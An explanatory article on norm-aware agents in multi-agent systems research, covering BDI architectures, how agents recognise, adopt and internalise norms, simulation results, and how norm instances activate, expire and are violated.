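# Norm-aware agents: how artificial agents reason about keeping and breaking rules

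## What is a norm-aware agent, and why let it break rules?

A norm-aware agent is a computer program that holds explicit rules, called norms, about what it must, must not or may do, and reasons about them when deciding how to act. Like other agents in this field, it perceives its surroundings and pursues goals without step-by-step instruction. Researchers study norm-aware agents mainly within multi-agent systems, in which many programs, often from different owners, share an environment and have to coordinate, trade or compete. The work dates from the late 1990s and borrows from legal theory, social science and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

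Programmers can also make software follow a rule by leaving it no way to do anything else. A norm-aware agent differs from such software because it can break a norm knowingly. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, ask three abilities of it: to violate a norm while understanding the consequences, to comply even where compliance means adding steps to its plan, and to switch to a different plan because of what the norm would cost. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the parts of a common agent design.)

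### A passenger and a ticket

Their running example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, share a ride, drive if it has a car, or take the train. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. An agent with no representation of this norm boards without a ticket, breaking a rule it does not know about. A norm-aware agent can buy a ticket first, ride without one and risk the fine, or compare both costs with the cost of driving and take the car.

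Winikoff and colleagues write the norm in ADICO, a format that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced for describing rules in human institutions. The name comes from its five parts.

| Part | What it records | In the ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the norm addresses | A passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may | Must |
| Aim | The action or state at issue | Have a valid ticket |
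| Condition | When the norm applies | When riding public transport |
| Or else | What follows a violation | Pay a fine |

The norm applies when the attributes and the condition both hold. The deontic part determines the type of norm. "Must" makes an obligation, as with the ticket, and "must not" makes a prohibition, such as a ban on phone calls in the carriage. "May" makes a permission, which by itself does not constrain behaviour. The "or else" part holds the sanction, which is usually another norm. For example, a passenger caught without a ticket must pay a fine, and that obligation needs its own "or else". The sequence ends with a punishment that someone can force on the violator.

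Norms of this sort come from an authority or an explicit agreement, and a designer writes them into the system. Social norms grow out of repeated behaviour and fade when people stop following them. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, illustrate the difference with an office where everyone starts work at nine. If the staff arrive then only because they have just dropped their children at school, nine is just the time they happen to arrive. Once the office treats nine as its standard, the standard itself gives them a reason to arrive then, even in the school holidays, and someone who always comes at ten slowly becomes an outsider. If the employer makes nine a rule of conduct and docks the pay of latecomers, the penalty is direct and known in advance. Dignum, Morley and colleagues reserve the word "obligation" for rules with such a penalty, though it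 more commonly covers any "must".

Some norms define concepts or create activities rather than telling anyone what to do. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) adopts this class from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, and many authors call its members constitutive rules. A rule about what counts as a valid ticket would be one. Such rules can give an agent a power that it has no permission to use. For example, a priest may have the power to marry a certain couple even though his church forbids it. If he performs the ceremony, the marriage is valid, but he faces a reprimand. Most research on norm-aware agents concerns prescriptions, which oblige, forbid or permit.

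### The control loop, and where a norm enters it

Most designs start from the BDI model, which computer scientists adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, desires are what it would like to bring about, and intentions are the goals and plans to which it has committed itself. The programmer supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event or goal it responds to), a context condition that has to hold before the agent can use it, and a body of actions and subgoals. The agent then repeats a cycle:

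1. **Perceive.** New events join a queue. For the commuter, the clock reaches eight.
2. **Update beliefs.** The agent records that it is a working day and that the car is at the garage.
3. **Select a goal.** From the events in the queue it picks one to deal with, here getting to work.
4. **Select a plan.** It collects the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose context condition it believes false (driving, without a car), and commits to one of the rest. That plan is now an intention.
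5. **Act.** It carries out the next step, drops any goal that it has reached or that has become impossible, and returns to the start.

The simplest place to put a norm is in the fourth step, as a filter that removes every plan that would violate it. The passenger agent would then never consider riding without a ticket. Filtering takes little computation, but the agent no longer decides whether to comply. Dignum and colleagues reject filtering goals for the same reason. An agent with such a filter obeys whenever it can, but they want the agent to have reasons for obeying. A designer can preserve the decision by keeping the offending plan in the list and counting the sanction against it, roughly as the goal-plan-tree method of Winikoff and colleagues does.

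A norm can also act earlier, as a source of goals. In the design of Dignum and colleagues, when an obligation's condition becomes true, a "deontic event" joins the external events in the agent's queue. This event may trigger one of the agent's plans, such as buying a ticket, and the new goal then competes with the agent's existing goals. An unscrupulous agent could instead respond to a burdensome obligation with a plan to evade it by leaving the country. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) took the idea further by separating desires from goals. Desires arise inside the agent, while obligations and norms arise from its dealings with others, and both groups can contain contradictions. Goals have to be achievable together, so the agent needs a step that turns these motives into a consistent set of goals.

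The third possibility is a norm about the agent's own reasoning. Suppose an agent called Al owes a task to Bob, and a norm requires Al to tell Bob if it does not intend to do the task. This duty depends on Al's intentions, so it does not exist until Al decides against the task, and an ordinary loop would leave it out of that decision. If Al decides to skip a trivial task and only discovers in the next cycle that it cannot reach Bob, it must either accept looking unreliable or try to undo its decision. Dignum and colleagues therefore add a step before Al generates its options, in which Al works out which duties each possible choice would trigger. Al then compares complete options: do the task, skip it and tell Bob, or skip it and keep quiet.

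### The argument for agents that can violate norms

An agent may need to reason about whether to follow a norm because its designer cannot foresee every situation it will meet. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a norm against deleting files is sensible until a file contains a virus. Circumstances can also make a norm obsolete, and an agent may have to deal with agents from another system that follow different norms. In a doctoral thesis on agents that reason about norms, Criado quotes an early statement of this problem by Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur: agents with fixed protocols "have no ways to respond to unpredictable changes". A designer can write exceptions into a norm, such as allowing infected files to be deleted, but only for situations that somebody has thought of.

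The next premise is that norms conflict. Dignum and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose owner wants one copy of a book and has $50 to spend. The agent bids $35 on eBay and promises to buy through a broker if the broker finds a copy for under $30. When the owner adds a deadline, the agent also orders the book from Amazon for $40. Then the eBay bid wins and the broker finds a copy at $28, so the agent owes $103 for three books. Cancelling the Amazon order carries a $10 fee, defaulting on eBay damages the owner's public reputation, and letting the broker down causes some trouble and loses a little private goodwill. Judged by the penalties, the agent should pay Amazon. A norm that public commitments take priority favours eBay, and the desire to save money favours the broker, since $28 plus the cancellation fee is less than $40. Whichever seller the agent pays, it must break its commitments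 to the other two, so an agent that could not break an obligation would have no option available.

The remaining premise is that norms come from outside the agent, from a society, an employer or a trading partner, and are not automatically its own goals. Andrighetto and colleagues reason that a society cannot intervene directly in how an autonomous individual decides. It can only attach consequences to what the individual does. An agent that cares more about something else than about those consequences will violate the norm.

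Advocates conclude from these premises that an agent should represent its norms and their sanctions explicitly and decide case by case whether to comply. The premises do not support this conclusion equally. Conflict between norms justifies violation only where full compliance is impossible, so an agent that obeyed whenever it could would be enough to handle it. The point about outside purposes gives the designer of a system reason to expect violations from other people's agents, but not to welcome them. Only the argument from unforeseen cases makes violation desirable, and it assumes that in cases the designer missed, the agent will make better decisions than it would by following the rule.

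Andrighetto and colleagues also argue that a specification that simply rules out illegal behaviour does not define what should happen when such behaviour occurs. Philosophers and logicians mostly agree that a genuine norm must be possible to break, since there is no need to forbid what cannot happen. Violations may also benefit the system as a whole by providing information about bad rules. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that monitors behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience and then chooses the institutional response. The system sanctions some disobedient agents but logs their acts as signals for reform. It also sanctions trolls, but gives them no influence on reform.

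### The case for making violation impossible

The alternative is regimentation, which makes violation impossible by design. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the general problem of getting agents to comply with a system's norms. On a railway, a ticket barrier is a form of regimentation and a ticket inspector is a form of enforcement. Criado distinguishes two regimentation techniques. In mediation, every message or request passes through a trusted component that blocks forbidden ones. In hard-wiring, the designer alters the agents so that they cannot form forbidden plans.

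Regimentation makes a system more predictable, because its behaviour does not depend on how well each agent reasons, and safer, because it prevents harm that a sanction would only punish afterwards. Under enforcement, inspectors also miss violations, and agents may find ways to block a sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a financial penalty can even increase violations, because it destroys the moral incentive to comply.

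But regimentation works in fewer cases than the barrier example suggests. It suits prohibitions rather than obligations, because a gate can stop an autonomous agent but can't make it act. This is why sellers rely on the buyer's wish to receive the goods. Hard-wiring requires access to the agent's internals, but in an open system other people own the agents. Mediation requires the action to pass through a channel that the system controls. Even the barrier only makes free travel difficult, since a determined passenger can break it.

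Given these limits, regimentation is the better choice where the forbidden act has to pass a checkpoint, the rule needs no exceptions and a single violation would do serious damage. Violable norms with sanctions are better for obligations, for conduct that nobody can check in advance, and for rules that it may sometimes be right to break. Criado reports that existing mixed systems make a similar division, regimenting the norms that protect the integrity of the application and enforcing the others. In one, a mediating component controls access to an organisation, while sanctions back the obligations of its members.

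### An architecture for deliberate violation

In 2000 Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur set out an architecture for agents that can violate norms. Agents can communicate norms to one another and adopt them. An adopted norm serves as a meta-goal, which is a goal about how the agent deliberates. It can influence how the agent generates goals, selects among them, generates plans and selects among those plans. The ticket norm, for example, could lead the passenger to form the goal of having a ticket, rank that goal above saving money, add a ticket purchase to the plan for taking the train, or choose a plan that avoids the train. Because the agent deliberates about the norm at each stage, it can also decide not to follow it.

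Criado credits the architecture with letting agents follow or violate norms deliberately, but considers it incomplete. Its designers list the tasks and deliberations an agent must carry out but do not specify how, and they do not formalise the logical connections between norms and the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. A programmer building the passenger would still have to decide what makes it adopt the ticket norm and what happens when the norm conflicts with a desire. BOID, an architecture published a year later, resolves such conflicts with a fixed priority order.

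## How does an agent recognise, accept and internalise a norm?

An agent can only weigh norms it knows about. Many designers build the norms in at the start, and BOID has no component for detecting new ones. Built-in norms are enough while the agent stays in a system whose rules its designer knew. An agent that moves between systems has to work out which norms are in force from what others do and say, and then decide whether to adopt them.

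### From an observed habit to an intention

In 1999 Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum described this process as a chain of mental steps. Castelfranchi's *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013) restates it in more detail. Suppose the passenger agent arrives in an unfamiliar city where people push their tickets into a small machine before boarding.

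1. **Recognition.** The agent comes to believe that the practice is a norm and that some authority stands behind it. If it takes the stamping for a local habit, the chain ends here.
2. **Relevance.** It comes to believe that the norm applies to it, in this situation. The chain ends if the norm covers only paper tickets and the agent has an electronic one.
3. **Acceptance.** It forms a normative goal, here to stamp its ticket because the norm requires it. An agent can believe that a norm exists and applies, and still form no such goal.
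4. **Decision.** It compares the normative goal with its other goals and turns it into an intention, or drops it.
5. **Action.** It carries out the intention. It can still violate the norm by accident, for example if the machine jams.

At the fourth step, the agent may drop the goal because it cannot comply, because another accepted norm conflicts with this one, or because it has a more important goal. In the last case, Castelfranchi expects the agent to consider how likely and severe the punishment is, how much it values respect for norms, how it would feel about a violation, and what else the violation would cause.

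The third step is the hardest to explain, since it turns somebody else's wish into the agent's own goal. Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption and defines it as follows:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, x adopts y's goal p when x has the goal p because x believes that y has it. The R stands for "relativised", meaning that the goal lasts only as long as the belief supporting it. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, give the example of wanting to go to the beach tomorrow because the forecast is sunny, a wish that disappears if the forecast changes.

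With a norm, y's goal is that every agent in a class C should do A. An agent that adopts this goal and believes it belongs to C derives a goal to do A itself, and it also wants the other members to comply. Castelfranchi uses this to explain why people who accept a norm start watching others and reproaching violators, although nobody has given them that job.

Castelfranchi also argues that a norm demands a certain attitude as well as certain behaviour. A pregnant woman on a bus may believe she has a right to a seat. If a man gets up because the bus has reached his stop, because he pities her, or because she offers him two dollars, she can sit down, but he has not acknowledged her right. Castelfranchi considers compliance ideal when it comes from recognising the norm's authority, and second best when it comes from fear of a fine. The two may look the same while inspectors are on duty, but an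 agent that complied only from fear has no reason to continue once they leave.

### Reasons for accepting a norm

Respect for authority is a weak motive to build into software that represents a particular owner. In the doctoral thesis *Social Power and Norms*, Lopez y Lopez (2003) therefore explains acceptance through the agent's own goals. Earlier researchers had proposed that an agent could reject a norm if its issuer lacks authority, exceeds that authority or pursues a personal interest, or if the norm does not benefit the group. Lopez y Lopez considers these tests too narrow. Agents adopt customs and agreements between equals without any authority behind them, and armed robbers take orders from a leader who shares out the loot unequally. The test of personal interest would also oblige employees to reject most of a private company's rules, because the owner makes them to earn a profit.

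The thesis replaces these tests with three conditions. The agent must be one of the norm's addressees, it must not have adopted the norm already, and the issuer must have some power over the agent that applies in the situation. Lopez y Lopez distinguishes eight such powers. The first four in the table depend on what the agents can do for or to each other, and the last four depend on the norms of a society they belong to.

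| Issuer's power | When the agent adopts the norm |
|---|---|
| Coercion | The issuer threatens goals that matter more to the agent than those the norm would hinder |
| Exchange | The issuer offers help with goals that matter more than those the norm would hinder |
| Support | Both belong to a group whose members help one another |
| Reciprocation | The issuer has helped the agent before |
| Legal authority | The society entitles the issuer to give the agent orders |
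| Legal punishment | The agent has broken a norm and the issuer may penalise it |
| Legal reward | The agent has a duty to reward the issuer for complying with a norm |
| Legal benefit | An existing norm already makes the agent responsible for the goals in question |

An agent can have a power without being able to use it on a given occasion. An agent that understands this difference can refuse an order that goes beyond the issuer's competence, so adopting norms doesn't mean accepting every order. But the table also includes threats that the society's own norms forbid, so it explains why a self-interested agent would adopt a norm, but not that the norm deserves to be adopted. Lopez y Lopez treats obeying an adopted norm as a separate decision, with its own strategies.

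### How EMIL-A detects and handles norms

In this account, the agent receives a fully formed norm from a known issuer. In EMIL-A, an architecture from a European project on how norms emerge, the agent first has to infer the norm. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes modules for recognition, adoption and compliance, and a mechanism that tracks salience. Salience is how active and important a norm appears to an agent in its group.

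**Recognition.** For each social input, the agent records who acted or spoke, what action the input concerns, who observed it and what type of input it was. The type may be plain behaviour, an assertion ("When asked, Paul answers"), a request ("Could you answer when asked?"), a deontic statement ("You must answer when asked") or a valuation ("It is impolite not to answer when asked"). Only a deontic statement or a valuation can start the recognition process. The agent then stores a candidate belief in its working memory and looks for confirmation in the other types of input. Once the share of agents that comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves to a long-term memory called the normative board. If no confirmation arrives within a fixed time, the agent discards the candidate.

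The module thus forms a normative belief only when the agent has both heard people state a rule and seen them follow it. An agent that sees every passenger stamp a ticket, but never hears that they must, will infer only a habit. It also will not form a normative belief about a rule that people keep repeating but nobody follows.

**Adoption.** A recognised norm can give an agent three beliefs, which Andrighetto and colleagues call the main belief (the norm exists), the belief of pertinence (it applies to me) and the enforcement belief (compliance brings rewards and violation brings penalties). The agent needs the first two to comply knowingly. The third is not part of the norm, but it usually provides the motive, because an agent adopts a goal from outside only if it expects this to help with a goal it already has, such as keeping its money.

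**Compliance.** The agent acts on the normative goal unless someone has already achieved it or it conflicts with a more important goal. In those cases, the agent suspends the normative goal until circumstances change.

**Enforcement.** Later versions also let the agent respond to other agents' violations, either with a penalty alone or with a penalty and a message identifying the broken norm. The EMIL literature reserves the word "sanction" for a penalty with a message. An agent must recognise the norm before it can send the message, and it becomes more likely to send it as the norm's salience rises.

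Salience runs from 0 to 1. In EMIL-I-A, the version of the architecture that can internalise norms, a newly recognised norm starts with a salience of 0.5. At every time step, the agent adds up the evidence from its own conduct and its neighbours', using the weights below, and adjusts the norm's salience.

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent's own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
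| Neighbours who comply | +0.33 |
| Violators whom nobody punishes | −0.66 |
| Bare penalties | +0.33 |
| Penalties with a message | +0.99 |
| Explicit appeals to the norm | +0.99 |

Andrighetto and colleagues based weights of this kind on the psychologist Robert Cialdini and others' research on littering. A penalty with an explanatory message counts three times as much as one without, so a norm can become more salient after a violation that is punished this way. Each agent sees only its own neighbours, so two members of the same society may disagree about how important a norm is.

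Criado, with Argente and Botti, also added norm recognition to a BDI agent whose beliefs and desires come in degrees. The architecture, called n-BDI, consists of separate units known as contexts, some for norms, some for mental attitudes and some for functions such as planning.

### Norm recognisers against imitators

Agents can arrive at a common behaviour by copying one another, so a recognition module needs to achieve something that copying cannot. Cecconi and colleagues tested this on a grid where agents move about and paint the cell they are on red, black or grey. Every agent has two goals: to imitate its neighbours and to minimise "interference" with the colours already around it. Norm recognisers have a third goal, to use the colour that the most salient norm prescribes, and can send messages such as "You must use grey". Each agent has a list of probabilities that determines which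 goal it follows at a given moment.

Interference depends on the cells that the agent can see. Red and black clash strongly, so painting a cell red adds 2 points of interference for every black cell in view, and painting it black adds 2 for every red cell. Grey clashes mildly with both, at 0.75 points a cell. If an agent sees four red cells, three black and one grey, painting red gives 3 × 2 + 0.75 = 6.75 points. Black gives 4 × 2 + 0.75 = 8.75, and grey gives 7 × 0.75 = 5.25, so grey is the best choice.

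Cecconi and colleagues varied the proportion of norm recognisers and ran each condition thirty times. Without recognisers, the whole grid ended up one colour, which could be any of the three. With recognisers, there was more grey. The number of runs that ended in two colours rose linearly with the proportion of recognisers, and grey was always one of the two.

Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but does not ensure that the result is socially desirable. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Under the model's formula, an all-red grid has no interference, so extra grey is an improvement only if grey is preferable for some reason outside the model. They acknowledge this, and suggest that grey might represent behaviour that causes less conflict or less environmental damage. The runs do establish that recognisers preserve alternatives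 that imitation eliminates.

In *Normal = Normative?*, Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) put up a barrier that stopped agents from moving between social settings. Unlike agents that simply follow the majority, agents with a recognition module could then form new normative beliefs and generate new norms, whatever the most frequent actions were.

In the painted-grid simulation, EMIL agents largely obey the norms they recognise, whatever their own motives. Cecconi and colleagues implemented only the recognition module, so although a recogniser sometimes pursues its other goals, it never checks whether the norm serves them. In the full architecture, recognition produces only a belief, and the adoption and compliance modules can each stop the process before the agent obeys. Andrighetto and Conte describe several alternative reasons for adopting a norm in EMIL-A and several routes to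 compliance. In the EMIL-I-A simulations, until agents internalise a norm they have recognised, they violate it whenever they estimate the chance of punishment at 30% or less. These simulations show that agents can recognise a norm without obeying it, but they model only fear of punishment, not the variety of reasons for adopting norms in the theory.

### Where the weighing stops

An agent that weighs the pros and cons of stopping at every red light wastes effort, and it will drive through once the police stop watching. Internalizing the norm removes this calculation. In Andrighetto and colleagues' account, the normative goal at first depends on an expected penalty. After internalization, the goal depends only on the belief that the norm exists, and the agent pursues it for its own sake.

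An agent can internalise a norm more deeply than this. Someone who gives up meat on ethical grounds may come to dislike the taste and then avoid meat without thinking of the norm. At the deepest level, the agent follows the norm without deciding to, as a driver does when braking at a red light. EMIL-I-A models only the first level, although its program skips the decision once the agent has internalised a norm.

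In the 2015 version of EMIL-I-A, an agent internalises a norm only when the norm's salience is at its maximum of 1 and the agent's calculation has given the same answer at least ten times in a row. A different answer resets the count. After internalising the norm, the agent stops calculating but continues to monitor salience. It abandons the norm if the norm's salience drops to 0 and another norm for the same situation has become more salient. Because salience must fall from 1 to 0 before the agent abandons a norm, the agent doesn't switch back and forth between two norms of similar salience.

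Andrighetto and colleagues propose other influences that the program leaves out. People more readily internalise a norm that fits their existing beliefs and values, or one that helps them deal with frequent problems when there is no time to think. They may also internalise a norm after finding that it benefits them personally, as when a smoker quits and food tastes good again. The researchers leave out emotions, though they accept that emotions play a significant role. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (2024) finds that emotions and shared values are important for adopting and maintaining norms. If the review is right, this omission is substantial. It lists integrating emotional dynamics among the tasks for future research.

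Researchers disagree about whether internalizing a norm simply means forming a habit. The modeller Joshua Epstein describes it as learning not to think about norms, as when a man getting dressed in the morning does not consider going out naked. Andrighetto and colleagues reply that this cannot explain how a driver who stops automatically at a red light drives on when a policeman waves her through.

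In Castelfranchi's 2013 account, a routine is a shortcut from a recognised situation to an action, bypassing the normative belief, the goal and the decision. These remain in the background, and the person can recover them. If an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a driver waiting at a red light, she may think explicitly that crossing is forbidden and that she should cross anyway. Someone can also begin by copying others and later come to understand that there is a rule. Some norms never become fully automatic; paying taxes, for instance, takes conscious thought every time.

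Castelfranchi calls it a paradox that people use sanctions to teach others to obey for reasons other than avoiding sanctions. He resolves the paradox by treating punishment mainly as a message that the act was wrong. The weights in EMIL-I-A follow the same idea, since a penalty with an explanation brings a norm closer to internalization than a penalty alone.

### What internalization does for cooperation

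Andrighetto and colleagues tested the idea with 100 agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each game, agents can punish a defector by giving up 1 unit to take away 4. Ten agents are educators, which hold a norm of cooperation from the start and spread it through messages. The others are either internalizers or strategic agents. Strategic agents know nothing of norms and repeat whichever action has earned them the most. All results are averages of 25 runs.

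In one series of experiments, punishment was possible until step 600 and then stopped completely. The internalizers needed about 600 steps to internalise the norm, so most had just done so when punishment ended. Cooperation remained stable only when there were many internalizers. When there were few, the strategic agents began to defect unpunished. The norm's salience then fell until the internalizers went back to calculating, and with no punishment to fear, they defected as well. Reducing punishment gradually gave a similar pattern.

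Populations with more internalizers also carried out fewer punishments and so used fewer resources to maintain cooperation. Part of this reduction arose because the population was fixed at 100, so each additional internalizer replaced a strategic agent, leaving fewer potential defectors to punish. However, Andrighetto and colleagues do not recommend a society made up entirely of internalizers. Some agents have to keep calculating whether to comply, because their defections prompt the others to reconsider a norm that has lost its purpose.

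In 2015 EMIL-I-A's designers moved their agents to a more complicated setting, a simulated market in which 50 agents ask one another for web services. Sharing a service keeps an agent busy for a while, during which it cannot look for the services it needs, so a selfish agent will take services and never provide any. Under one of two competing norms, agents share whenever asked, and under the other they share only while they can still guarantee high quality. Each simulation lasted 20,000 steps, and the results are again averages of 25 runs.

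The demanding test was a cycle of changing conditions:

- **Up to step 2,000**, providers could serve any number of clients well, and the agents internalised "always share".
- **At step 2,000**, capacity fell to three clients while requesters still wanted high quality. The agents switched to the quality norm.
- **After step 5,000**, requesters accepted low quality, and "always share" returned.
- **At step 15,000**, requesters wanted high quality again, and the agents went back to the quality norm.

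The agents adapted less well in a steadier condition, with capacity at three and high expectations from the start. Those that internalised the quality norm generally remained a minority. While services are plentiful, every high-quality transaction complies with both norms and keeps "always share" salient, so the agents cannot tell from the evidence which norm is in force.

The designers then ran the same cycle with mixtures of internalizers and reward learners, changing the proportions ten agents at a time. Reward learners choose at random a quarter of the time and otherwise choose whatever has brought them the most reward. The share of successful transactions, in which a requester received a service of the quality it wanted, rose in proportion to the number of internalizers.

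This result shows that agents with norms cooperate better than agents without them, but it is weaker evidence about internalization. As before, an agent loses 1 unit when it punishes and its target loses 4, so the reward learners never punish. The internalizers lose the same amount, but their program ignores this loss when they decide whether to punish. Adding internalizers to the market therefore also adds enforcement. Isolating the effect of internalization would have required a group of agents that recognise and enforce norms but never stop calculating, which the experiment lacked. The designers also acknowledge not having shown that internalization saves computing time, which was one of the reasons for building it.

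A further experiment varied how many agents knew the norms at the start. When none did, the population never recognised them, because nobody stated a norm or explained a penalty. Having 10% of the agents know the norms was enough for the population to recognise them, and after about step 5,000 the initial number no longer made a difference.

The designers also tested emergencies by giving each urgent request a preset salience, which the agent compares with the norm's salience. The agents broke the quality norm when a request was more salient than the norm, as the driver does for the ambulance. But their neighbours recorded each exception as an unpunished violation, and the norm lost salience. Occasional emergencies did no lasting harm, but frequent ones made the agents start calculating again whether to comply, because the salience mechanism cannot distinguish a justified exception from a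 norm that is falling out of use.

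## When does a norm start to bind an agent, and when does it stop?

A norm that an agent has adopted binds it only some of the time. The passenger with the ticket norm has no duty while walking to work. A duty begins when the passenger boards a train and ends with the journey, and a new one begins on the next trip.

To track when a norm binds an agent, designers separate the general norm from its instances. An instance is the norm applied to a particular agent and situation, with its variables filled in. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) calls general norms "conditional" and their instances "detached", while *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) calls them "abstract" and "specific". *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) counts a norm as fulfilled only if the agent fulfils every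 instance of it. A passenger who pays the fare on Monday but not on Tuesday has fulfilled one instance and violated another.

Designs differ in who creates the norm instances. In N-2APL, the programming language of Alechina and colleagues, an outside organisation monitors the environment and sends each agent its instances. When a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer, for example, the organisation sends the reviewer a duty to return the review before the notification date, with blacklisting as the sanction. In ν-BDI, the architecture of Meneguzzi and colleagues, the agent derives instances from its own beliefs, so it will miss a norm if it does not know the relevant facts. Panagiotidi warns that an agent may conclude that it has violated nothing while the system's monitor records a violation, and wants both to use the same definitions. Shared definitions would make them agree on what a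 norm means, but they could still disagree about whether it was violated if they have different information.

### How ν-BDI creates and removes instances

A general norm in ν-BDI has four parts, written ⟨ν, Act, Exp, id⟩:

- **ν** is a deontic formula with constraints. O φ ∘ Γ means that the agent must bring about φ, and F φ ∘ Γ that it must not. Here φ is an action or a belief about the state of the world, and Γ limits the values of its variables, as in 2 ≤ Z ≤ 4.
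- **Act** is the activation condition.
- **Exp** is the expiration condition.
- **id** is an identifier.

The constraints let one norm cover many cases. An agent fulfils an obligation by acting on any one of the permitted values, but a prohibition rules out every value in its range.

After each change in its beliefs, the agent looks for substitutions, which are ways of filling in a norm's variables. It creates an instance for a substitution σ if three conditions hold:

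1. The activation condition, with σ applied, follows from its beliefs.
2. The expiration condition, with σ applied, does not.
3. The agent does not already hold an instance with the same deontic formula and expiration condition.

The instance is ⟨ν·σ, Exp·σ, nid⟩, where nid is a new identifier. It no longer contains the activation condition, so it stays in force even if that condition becomes false again. The agent removes it once the expiration condition follows from its beliefs. If Ω is the current set of instances and Bel the new beliefs, the whole update is:

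Ω ← (Ω ∪ activate(Bel)) \ deactivate(Bel)

Storing instances is optional, but it lets the agent match the general norms only once per belief change, rather than for every plan it considers.

### A flood, step by step

Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the rule with software assistants that help emergency teams during a flood. Two norms apply:

- ⟨F evacuate(X, Y), ¬safe(Y), safe(Y), f1⟩ forbids evacuating people from any area X into an unsafe area Y, until Y is safe again.
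- The second norm, o1, has the formula O deploy(Z, X), where Z must lie between X+1 and X+3. It requires the agent to send emergency services to area X from a nearby area Z. The duty begins when X is at high risk and everyone has left it, and ends when X is secure.

John and Mary are in area 1, which is at high risk, and an emergency worker called Lee is in area 3. The agent carries out a plan with three actions.

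| Action | New beliefs | Effect on the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate area 1 | Area 1 is blocked, area 2 is unsafe | A ban on evacuating people into area 2 begins |
| Evacuate area 1 into area 2 | John and Mary are in area 2, area 1 is clear | The agent violates the ban, and a duty to send services to area 1 from area 2, 3 or 4 begins |
| Deploy services from area 3 to area 1 | Area 1 is secure, area 2 is safe | The agent fulfils the duty, and both instances expire |

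The ban is ⟨F evacuate(X, 2), safe(2), f1.1⟩. X is still a variable, so the ban covers evacuations into area 2 from anywhere. The duty is ⟨O deploy(Z, 1) ∘ {2 ≤ Z ≤ 4}, secured(1), o1.1⟩. The agent could have complied with both by moving people to area 3 and sending services from area 4.

A norm instance binds the agent from the action after the one that activates it. Otherwise, the agent would have to foresee which norms each action would trigger. The instance still applies to the action that ends it, so the deployment from area 3 can both fulfil the duty and end it. Sending services from area 5 would also secure area 1 and end the duty, but it would violate the duty because area 5 is outside the permitted range.

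### The states of an instance

A norm instance moves from inactive to active to expired. ν-BDI separately determines whether the agent has fulfilled or violated it, and does so at different times for obligations and prohibitions.

| State | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No instance exists yet | No instance exists yet |
| Active | The agent has created the instance and not removed it | The agent has created the instance and not removed it |
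| Fulfilled | As soon as the agent does what the norm requires | At expiry, if the agent has not broken the ban |
| Violated | At expiry, if the agent has not done what the norm requires | As soon as the agent breaks the ban |
| Expired | The expiration condition holds | The expiration condition holds |

An instance can therefore be in two of these states at once. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tracks duties about the use of data. In its hospital example, a doctor must sign a diagnostic report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. The patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30, so a check after the deadline lists the duty as both fulfilled and expired. The program also has a state called "not satisfied", for a duty that the agent has not yet performed but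 still has time to perform.

The table applies to duties that require something to happen once. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) sorts obligations by how long they last and what fulfils them, with examples from an Australian code for telephone companies.

| Type | When a company violates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | It does not act at the single step when the duty is in force | Acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately |
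| Achievement | It does not act at any step in the period | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Maintenance | It fails to comply at one or more steps in the period | Take no credit action over a disputed sum while the complaint is unresolved |

As the last example suggests, a prohibition is a maintenance obligation to avoid something. ν-BDI handles prohibitions, but all its obligations are achievement obligations.

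### After a violation

Designers have to decide whether a duty survives its deadline. In ν-BDI the duty ends at the deadline, perhaps with a penalty. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention that a taxpayer who misses the deadline still owes the tax, but their definitions cannot represent this with a single norm. If the norm expires on the due date, the duty ends even if the tax is unpaid, and if it expires on payment, paying late never violates it. The designer would need a second norm requiring late payment.

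Governatori calls a duty that survives its violation "perdurant". For example, if a telephone company must acknowledge an email within two days and misses the deadline, it has violated the duty but must still acknowledge the email, as well as accept any penalty. Making a duty perdurant is better when late performance still has value, as with taxes and complaints. A review that arrives after the conference has notified the authors has little value, so the duty to provide it can lapse.

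A definition of violation can also fail to cover late performance. Under the written definition of Akaichi and colleagues, a duty is violated if the deadline has passed and there is no record of the action. A doctor who signs late, after 13 hours, has neither fulfilled nor violated the duty. Their algorithm avoids this by treating a late signature as a violation.

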